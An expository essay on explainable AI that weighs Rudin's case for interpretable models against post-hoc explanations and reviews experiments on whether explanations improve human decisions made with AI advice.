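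Rudin adds that a simpler model can reach the same predictions from different features, so matching the outputs is not enough. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear model may use race to approximate their nonlinear effects, and COMPAS itself may not use race.

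Rudin also describes problems with using black boxes in practice. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them, and she shows nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

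### A dilemma and a regress

Afroogh and colleagues go further and give two arguments that post-hoc explanation is paradoxical. One, the "deep-superficial paradox", is that no explanation can be both truthful and useful. An explanation deep enough to describe the model's workings faithfully overwhelms almost everyone who reads it, while a superficial one is easy to read but leaves out or invents so much that users only think they understand the model.

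Their other argument concerns proxy models, the simpler models that stand in for a black box. If a proxy M₂ matches the black box M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ was already interpretable and M₂ is superfluous. If M₂ doesn't match, the relation between the two remains opaque, and a third model M₃ is needed to explain it. M₃ must in turn either be complete, which makes the whole arrangement unnecessary, or be explained by an M₄, and so on without end. They compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

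The comparison with Russell's set is too strong, because the proxy argument leads to a superfluous proxy or a series of further questions, not to a contradiction. And a proxy that makes the black box superfluous has worked well, as the rent formula did.

The regress depends on the claim that every incomplete explanation needs another explanation. A city map leaves out nearly everything about the city, but its users need only a scale, a legend and some idea of what it omits, not a second map. Similarly, someone who uses a proxy can measure how often it agrees with the black box on realistic cases without building a third model.

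Afroogh and colleagues call a proxy complete if it represents the black box's computation "in sufficient detail", and faithful if its internal process is approximately the same. How much detail is sufficient depends on the purpose. Under these definitions, a proxy could be detailed enough to check whether a loan model penalises late payments and still be far simpler than the model, so it would be neither superfluous nor in need of further explanation.

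The dilemma has a similar gap, because it treats omission and error as the same fault. Rudin herself describes a lending model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The bank can show a rejected applicant only the rule that applied, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". This rule leaves out almost everything about the model, but it is true, easy to understand, and enough to explain the refusal fully. Counterfactual explanations of a black box can also be short and true. Rudin's main objection to them is the practical one that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

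### Good enough for a purpose

The philosopher John Zerilli defends simplified explanations. As Herrera reports, Zerilli accepts that XAI has sacrificed completeness, and even realism, to give people something they can understand, and he considers this broadly the right approach. He thinks a "satisficing" explanation, one that is good enough for its purpose, should suffice for judging a decision's credentials when nobody urgently needs a deeper account.

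The map analogy supports Zerilli on completeness but not on realism, since a map that puts a bridge in the wrong place is worse than one that leaves it out. Zerilli also makes an exception for urgent needs. A defendant who may go to jail because of a score plausibly has such a need, so Zerilli and Rudin may disagree less about bail than about film recommendations.

Philosophers of science have a better defence of explanations that are partly false. Oh and Jin draw on work by Elgin, Potochnik and others on idealisation, which holds that an inaccurate scientific model can be valuable for what it reveals. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false of every real gas, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related, which a description of every molecule would obscure. Sullivan has applied this idea to neural networks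 as models of the world. One can extend it to explanations, since an explanation is a model of the network.

But physicists know roughly where the gas law breaks down, for example at very high pressures, whereas people who read a LIME explanation usually don't know where it fails. Afroogh and colleagues point out that explanation models tend to be least accurate near the black box's decision boundary, where the borderline applicants are. This makes them poor idealisations, because they fail mostly in the cases people ask about.

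So the third step of Rudin's argument is stronger than the first two. An incomplete explanation can still be true, and even a slightly false one can be useful, but users need to know where the explanation fails, and for most black boxes they don't. This is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model if its predictions are good enough.

### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that one reads from the top until one applies. Rudin gives this example, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

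- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS derived it from data. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

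(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Older programs added conditions one at a time and could end up with 200 when five would have been enough. CORELS finds the best possible list, which is hard because the number of candidate lists is enormous. It uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them, and took less than a minute on the Florida data behind this example.

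A scoring system adds up points. One that Rudin shows for arrest within three years of release has five items. Among them, two or more prior arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 adds a point, and an age of 40 or more subtracts one. The total then gives the risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

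These percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, so the estimated risk is 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, for an estimated risk of 26.9%. Doctors have written hundreds of such systems by hand. A program can now choose the items and their whole-number points together, which usually works better than rounding the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model.

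A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each curve f depends on a single feature, so plotting it shows how the score changes with, for example, income. The curves add up to the score exactly, and a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the other features.

Additive models share this weakness. A curve for debt alone cannot reproduce the earlier loan example, where the effect of debt depended on income. Developers can add a term for income and debt together, which a person can still read as a small table, but such tables become unmanageable when many features interact at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models compete with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate.

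### Does accuracy suffer?

DARPA's announcement contained a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart plots no real data and its axes have no units. She considers the trade-off a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as the entries on a loan form or in a criminal record.

Her most famous evidence is a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial product with more than 130 inputs. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested COMPAS and CORELS, which produces lists of a few rules, on ProPublica's data about reoffending within two years. It counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The rule lists did as well as COMPAS over ten rounds of testing on held-out defendants. They were right in 66.5% of cases on average and COMPAS in 66.0%, with standard deviations of almost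 two percentage points.

Both models made wrong predictions for about a third of the defendants, and both produced far more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. The rule list in Rudin's paper doesn't use race, but it does use criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. A readable list can still be unfair, although its readers can see which features they would have to argue about.

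The comparison is also weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin believes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. It was no more accurate than three rules, which shows that keeping it secret did not make it more accurate. Testing the effect of complexity requires comparing interpretable models with complex ones trained on the same data.

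A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO allows such a comparison. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it, apparently assuming that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. One team submitted an interpretable model anyway and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on the competition's data, which have 23 features:

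| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before it) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The figures varied by about two percentage points between rounds of testing, so the differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72%.

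Interpretability can even improve accuracy when the data are messy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models brought larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Competitions on a fixed data set leave out the work of finding and correcting such problems.

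### Many good models

Rudin's theory of why simple models do so well starts from a remark by the statistician Leo Breiman. He noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four accounts of a murder conflict. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) made the idea precise. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in a class F, the Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good:

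{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

We can picture all these models as points in a space where similar models are close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within distance δ, and the Rashomon set has room for ten balls of radius δ that don't overlap, then each ball contains a simple model, so at least ten simple models are almost as good as the best. The assumption that a simple model is always nearby is plausible for decision trees, because a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one, but it may not hold for other types of model.

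Rudin and colleagues explain that noise makes large Rashomon sets more likely. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on things that no application form records, such as a future illness. A complicated model can memorise such accidents in the training data, but this makes it worse on new borrowers. Developers notice this in testing and restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are close to the best. Simple models should therefore do well for bail, credit and many medical predictions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several types of algorithm and checking whether they perform about equally, as a rough test.

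The theory also explains why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. The outputs of a fixed model usually contain no noise, so an imitation has to reproduce every detail of its behavior, including what it learned from chance patterns in its training data. A simple model trained on what borrowers did can leave those patterns out. Rudin and colleagues conclude that explaining an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even where predicting real outcomes doesn't.

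But the Rashomon effect also creates a problem for interpretable models. On the FICO data, scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate increased the error measure by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the additive model. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries increased it by 1% for the trees and 8% for the additive model. Good models can also disagree about individual people. An applicant may therefore be refused and given a faithful reason, when an equally accurate model would have given a different reason or not refused them at all.

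Rudin and colleagues see this as an opportunity. Their software has listed the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, and experts can browse them for one that is fairer or fits their knowledge better. Choosing a model deliberately is an improvement, but the applicant then needs to know why the bank chose its model as well as how the model works.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results mostly support a weaker version of Rudin's claim, that interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate, though the difference depends on the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews work on both sides. In one study of 16 classification tasks from pharmaceutical research, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but the difference was limited.

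*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the penalty can vary. It compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven data sets, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best black box by 0.015 on one data set and by 0.19 on another. XNNTab, a neural network designed so that people can interpret its internal features, came within 0.02 of the best black box or beat it on six data sets and trailed it by 0.064 on the other. The comparison includes no generalised additive model. It was also run by XNNTab's developers, and Rudin has warned that researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

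The largest recent study cannot settle the question because it tested no black boxes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. For predicting quantities, two methods usually performed best: explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification, which includes decisions such as bail and credit, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set didn't predict which one would be. Methods that look for very small models also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues cite a separate comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, centred on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

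These findings bear on two rules that Rudin proposed to lawmakers. The stricter rule would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Since developers often can't know how much accuracy an interpretable model would sacrifice until they have tried to build one, the milder rule is better supported as a general requirement. It would also counter a commercial incentive to sell black boxes, because a company can charge for every prediction from a secret model but can hardly do so for a model that consists of three published rules.

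A strict rule favoring interpretable models makes sense where the evidence already supports it, as it largely does for predicting reoffending. Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default in such cases, except where nobody needs a reason for the prediction or where building an interpretable model is impractical.

### Images and text

The case for simple models is weakest when the input is pixels or words. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short list of important pixels is not useful, and deep networks are far more accurate than rule lists on such data. Rudin proposes restricting the network so that people can read its last steps. Her group's prototype network for recognising birds compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species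 and chooses the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, though harder to train.

The similarities determine the answer, so the explanation is not post hoc. But the network learned for itself what counts as similar, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it compared their colour, texture or lighting. This resembles Rudin's complaint about heatmaps.

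Concept bottleneck models go further by basing their predictions on concepts that people have named. One part of the model estimates, for example, whether a bird has a striped crown and a yellow beak, and a simple model then uses these estimates to predict the species. An expert who sees a wrong estimate can correct it and get a new prediction. However, people usually have to label the concepts in the training images. The step from pixels to "striped crown" also remains a black box, and the exact values of the estimates can encode information beyond the named concepts.

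Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that Rudin's choice no longer exists in many settings, because no decision tree can do what a language model does. He proposes to take the decision away from the language model. In his example of an office that assesses benefit claims, experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts with explicit probabilities for how they depend on one another. The language model extracts facts such as income and residency from the documents, the Bayesian network computes eligibility, and a language model puts the result into words. A claimant could then challenge a particular fact or a particular link in the diagram.

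The proposal describes a design but includes no experiment, and Leonelli regards the translation from text into the network's variables as its most uncertain part. The network can send contradictory facts back for another reading. But if the language model misreads an income and the wrong figure is consistent with the rest of the file, the interpretable part will compute a clear and traceable decision from the wrong number.

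## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A person can understand a model's reasons and still decide no better than before. In DARPA's theory, explanations give people a better mental model of the AI, which leads to better decisions. The second step has to be tested separately, whether the explanation comes from LIME or from a formula that anyone can read. In the usual experiment, an AI recommends an answer in each of several cases, and some participants also see an explanation. Participants make the final decisions, and researchers compare these with the right answers.

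### Accuracy and reliance

Three accuracies matter: the person's alone (H), the AI's alone (A), and the person's with the AI's help (T). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two kinds of success. In human augmentation, the person does better with the AI than without it, so T > H. In synergy, which other researchers call complementary performance, the two together do better than the better of them alone:

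T > max(H, A).

When an AI alone would do better than a person using it, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to improve their results, even a misleading explanation. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its recommendations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to estimating house prices, and in all of them the AI would have done better without the human.

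To do better than the AI, people have to reject its advice selectively. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. For yes-or-no questions, let o be the share of wrong recommendations that people accept and u the share of correct ones that they reject. Then

T = A × (1 − u) + (1 − A) × (1 − o).

If an AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, a user who catches half of its 16 errors gains 8 right answers. But if the same user also rejects a tenth of the correct recommendations, the team loses 8.4 right answers and does slightly worse than the AI alone. So an explanation has to do more than make people more sceptical.

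For numerical estimates, researchers often measure reliance on the AI with the weight of advice, |g₂ − g₁| / |m − g₁|, where g₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the AI's estimate and g₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman objected to the usual definition of over-reliance. Suppose a doctor correctly judges that an AI is more likely than she is to be right about a scan, and accepts its advice, but the AI turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would call this over-reliance, even though accepting the advice was the better choice at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be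 right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether accepting it was sensible at the time. Most experiments grade outcomes, so some of the over-reliance they report may be reasonable behaviour. Ma's 2024 survey of the field, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also found that experiments differ in what they measure even when their goals are similar.

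### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of their tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The team recruited 1,626 people online and, after a screening test, kept about 100 for each version of each task. People who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

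One group saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 63%, while other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, depending on the group, LIME highlighted words supporting the recommended answer, words supporting each answer, or words supporting each answer only when the AI was unsure. For another group, a researcher chose the highlights by hand. At the time, no software could write sensible explanations for the law questions, so a researcher condensed the arguments in a preparation book and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers.

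On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer. On all three tasks, every human-AI team did better than either the person or the AI alone. But none of the explanations did significantly better than showing just the recommendation and confidence, and hand-picked highlights did no better than the software's.

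Two effects roughly cancelled out in these averages. Explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. For example, a highlighted opening sentence full of praise could lead someone to overlook a review's negative ending. Accuracy didn't drop in this way on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's errors there without help.

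DARPA's retrospective had reported the opposite, that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that participants in projects such as Druce and colleagues' StarCraft study had time to learn the AI's recurring faults. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw explanations one case at a time and had to judge from each whether the case was an exception.

The two effects also make some positive results hard to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explained advice, but participants saw only correct advice. They could not over-rely on it, so an explanation that made them more gullible would have appeared just as effective as one that made them more discerning.

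Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested both good and bad advice on 457 American clinicians, in an experiment that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, their accuracy was 73.0%. Half of them saw an AI's predictions alone and half saw the same predictions with heatmaps. For some patients, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

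| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when a biased AI's predictions came with heatmaps, and by about two points more without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The biased predictions caused the drop, and the heatmaps did not prevent it. This weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard, because one of the main reasons to have them is to warn professionals when a model is relying on the wrong things.

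### A readable formula and an odd apartment

LIME and heatmaps can misdescribe a model, which might explain these results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself, a linear formula for the price of an apartment. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants.

In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a model, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Its coefficients were either visible or hidden, making it a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models made the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

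People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. People with a model made more accurate estimates than people without one, though they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether participants noticed the models' mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bathrooms per bedroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could work out why, but they corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, and those who saw the formula did worse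 than those who saw a black box.

A second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, produced much the same results. In later experiments, when participants estimated each price before they saw the model, those who saw the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. So the coefficients probably took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The eight-feature formula, which gave them the most to read, also led to the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

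These experiments are a problem for Rudin's claim that readable models make decisions safer, but they address only part of her argument. The participants were laypeople who spent a short time on each price. A developer or auditor with more time to study the same formula could ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth $350,000, and correct the formula for all later users. An applicant could also use it to contest a decision. The experiments show that a transparent model is a poor substitute for examining the apartment itself, at least for someone who has to study the model and the apartment at the same time.

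### Feeling helped and being helped

Trust is a feeling of confidence in a system, which researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour, which they measure by recording what people do with the system's advice. Afroogh and colleagues draw a similar distinction and add that people can depend on a system because of its record without understanding how it works. In experiments on explanations, trust and reliance often diverge.

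In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 57% of the people who saw only the AI's confidence said its help was useful. Adding hand-picked highlights, which also covered the second answer when the AI's confidence was low, raised this to 70% but did not significantly improve people's decisions. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions.

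Doctors can also misjudge what influences them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced their prescriptions, but explaining it with a simple list of important features didn't increase that influence. How useful doctors said they found the explanations was unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. The experiment didn't measure the quality of treatment, so it doesn't show whether the doctors were right to ignore the explanations.

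Explanations can also make people more confident while making their decisions worse. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a document-matching task that stood in for assigning submitted research papers to reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods became more confident, and most believed the highlights helped, but they chose worse matches than people who saw only the model's scores.

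An explanation may increase trust even if it has no content. In an experiment from the 1970s, psychologists asked people waiting at a photocopier to let them go first. For small jobs, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a similar idea on users of a program that recommends meals. Placebo explanations, which were phrased as reasons but gave no information, led to about as much trust as real explanations. The study had only 30 participants, so it cannot show that the two are equally effective. Fok and Weld cite Eiband's study as one of several in which the presence of explanations was enough to increase trust.

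Weber and colleagues doubt that explanations promote trust at all, and the evidence is mixed. But the placebo result is a problem for the field either way, because if explanations raise trust regardless of their content, a developer can use them to win trust for a bad model as easily as for a good one. DARPA's goal was appropriate trust, which can't be measured by a questionnaire that records only how much people trust a system.

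### The average of many experiments

The result of a single experiment depends on its task, so Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several versions, which gave 370 comparisons. Because the experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy or errors in dollars, the team converted the results to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results, with a small correction. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

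On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the combination beats both depends partly on which partner is better to begin with. Explanations made no significant difference:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 142 | 228 |
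| Team against the person alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.25 | −0.21 |

The figures are almost the same in both columns, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. But the columns mostly come from different experiments, with different tasks and participants. Researchers may add explanations where a task is hard or where people distrust the AI, which could hide a benefit. The results also varied enormously, so an average near zero may include some explanations that help and others that do harm. The meta-analysis is good evidence against the idea that adding any explanation usually helps, but weaker evidence about any particular kind of explanation.

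Chen and Talwalkar report a more direct comparison from a working environment. Researchers working with the fraud-detection company Feedzai gave professional analysts historical online purchases whose outcome the company already knew. They compared the analysts' average performance when they saw only the model's score with their performance when they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, which traces a prediction through the branches of decision trees. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, because the analysts were the intended users and the task was close to their daily work.

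Many explanation methods have been published for medicine, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weak. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Other studies of the eight measured understanding, trust and satisfaction instead. For instance, a survey of 97 clinicians found high trust in GradCAM heatmaps but did not test whether the heatmaps improved their diagnoses.

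### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

The best evidence that explanations help comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They too tested professionals, and they compared an AI with heatmaps to the same AI without them, so they could separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

In the first of two experiments, factory workers at Siemens each inspected images of 200 electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty parts. The sample was a whole shift, probably 48 people, since they made 9,600 assessments in total. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the AI. Half also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI located a possible defect. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either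 a score alone or a score and a heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty products or diseased lungs that people recognised and the share of faultless products or healthy lungs that they cleared.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
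| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **X-rays** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

The factory workers with heatmaps accepted more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones than their colleagues without heatmaps, and took no longer over each image. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone. Explanations were supposed to help in this way. The experiment doesn't establish complementary performance in the strict sense, because nobody inspected the products without AI, but it seems unlikely that unaided workers would have done better than 96.3%.

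The radiologists improved for a different reason. They raised false alarms on about 32% of healthy images without heatmaps and 23% with them, as calculated from their balanced accuracy and the share of lesions they found. The AI alone raised false alarms on only 7%, so most of the radiologists' false alarms must have come from overruling a correct all-clear. Cautious doctors might well do this, since a missed lesion is worse than an unnecessary scan. The heatmaps made them more willing to accept the AI's judgement, including when it was wrong, which is the pattern Bansal and colleagues found.

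So the radiologists benefited mainly because they had been relying too little on an AI that was usually right. The same heatmaps might have lowered accuracy if the AI had been worse, or if the doctors had already agreed with it too readily. The factory result is more encouraging because the workers became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

### When checking is cheap enough

When an explanation marks a spot on a circuit board in red, a worker can compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board and decide within seconds whether a part is missing. A list of influential features is rarely so easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this difference in effort explains much of the disagreement between studies. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed over-reliance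 on AI to mental shortcuts, such as anchoring on the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people decide whether to engage with a task by weighing the effort against what they would gain.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs someone 50 cents and the AI is wrong in one case out of five. Checking every answer then saves 10 cents per case on average. If finding the answer unaided takes effort that the person would pay 30 cents to avoid, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if assessing it takes 5 cents' worth of effort, but not if it takes 25 cents' worth. If solving the task alone takes only 5 cents' worth of effort, the explanation adds little.

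Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the exit. In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were easy. As the mazes became harder, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. The next two experiments varied how easy the explanations were to follow, and easier ones reduced over-reliance more. In the fourth, people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned more money. In the fifth, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

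These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without forcing people to think first. They also suggest why explanations did not help with the law questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, since reading an argument and checking its logic takes about as much effort as answering the question. But mazes are a favourable case, because anyone can trace a route and see whether it hits a wall, without expertise or knowledge of the future. The idea also assumes that people roughly know how often the AI errs and how much an error matters, and a new user of a medical system may know neither.

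### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld generalize this into the hypothesis that an explanation helps people and AI achieve complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to computer science problems where finding a solution may take extremely long but checking one is quick, so an AI can do the search and its user can check the result. For example, it can be very hard to colour a large map-like network with three colours so that no neighbours match, but a person can check a given colouring just by looking at each pair of neighbours.

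An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. If the route through the maze is open, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults, but consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to someone deciding a single case. A feature attribution can be perfectly faithful and still not help with such a decision. A loan officer who learns that income added 30 points to a loan score still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. If the attribution agrees with the officer's intuition, it may only reinforce a mistake.

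Fok and Weld support the hypothesis with a table of 29 results. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification and the team failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three, including Bansal and colleagues' two types of task, teams outperformed both, but they also did so when shown just the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. These five results come from mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two experiments in which people could interact with explanations in words.

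This pattern deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were public, and the table contains no case where people could verify the answer but still gained nothing. One of the table's five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had counted it among the experiments without complementary performance, because the AI was better than the best human players.

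In the factory experiment, the workers used heatmaps to catch nearly all of the AI's mistakes, although Fok and Weld's table treats heatmaps on images as explanations that don't allow verification. Plausibly, a heatmap does allow verification when it points to a part that is visibly missing, and Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person and the task. But if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has helped, no result could disprove the hypothesis. To test it, they would have to measure how quickly and reliably people can check answers with the explanation, and then predict its effect on their decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to this by deliberately varying how much effort checking took.

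The document-matching task also supports the hypothesis. After popular explanation methods had made people's choices worse, the researchers highlighted sentences in the candidate documents that resembled the text to be matched. These highlights showed people the evidence they needed to compare the documents themselves, without explaining the model. Participants did better with the highlights than with the scores alone or with the model explanations.

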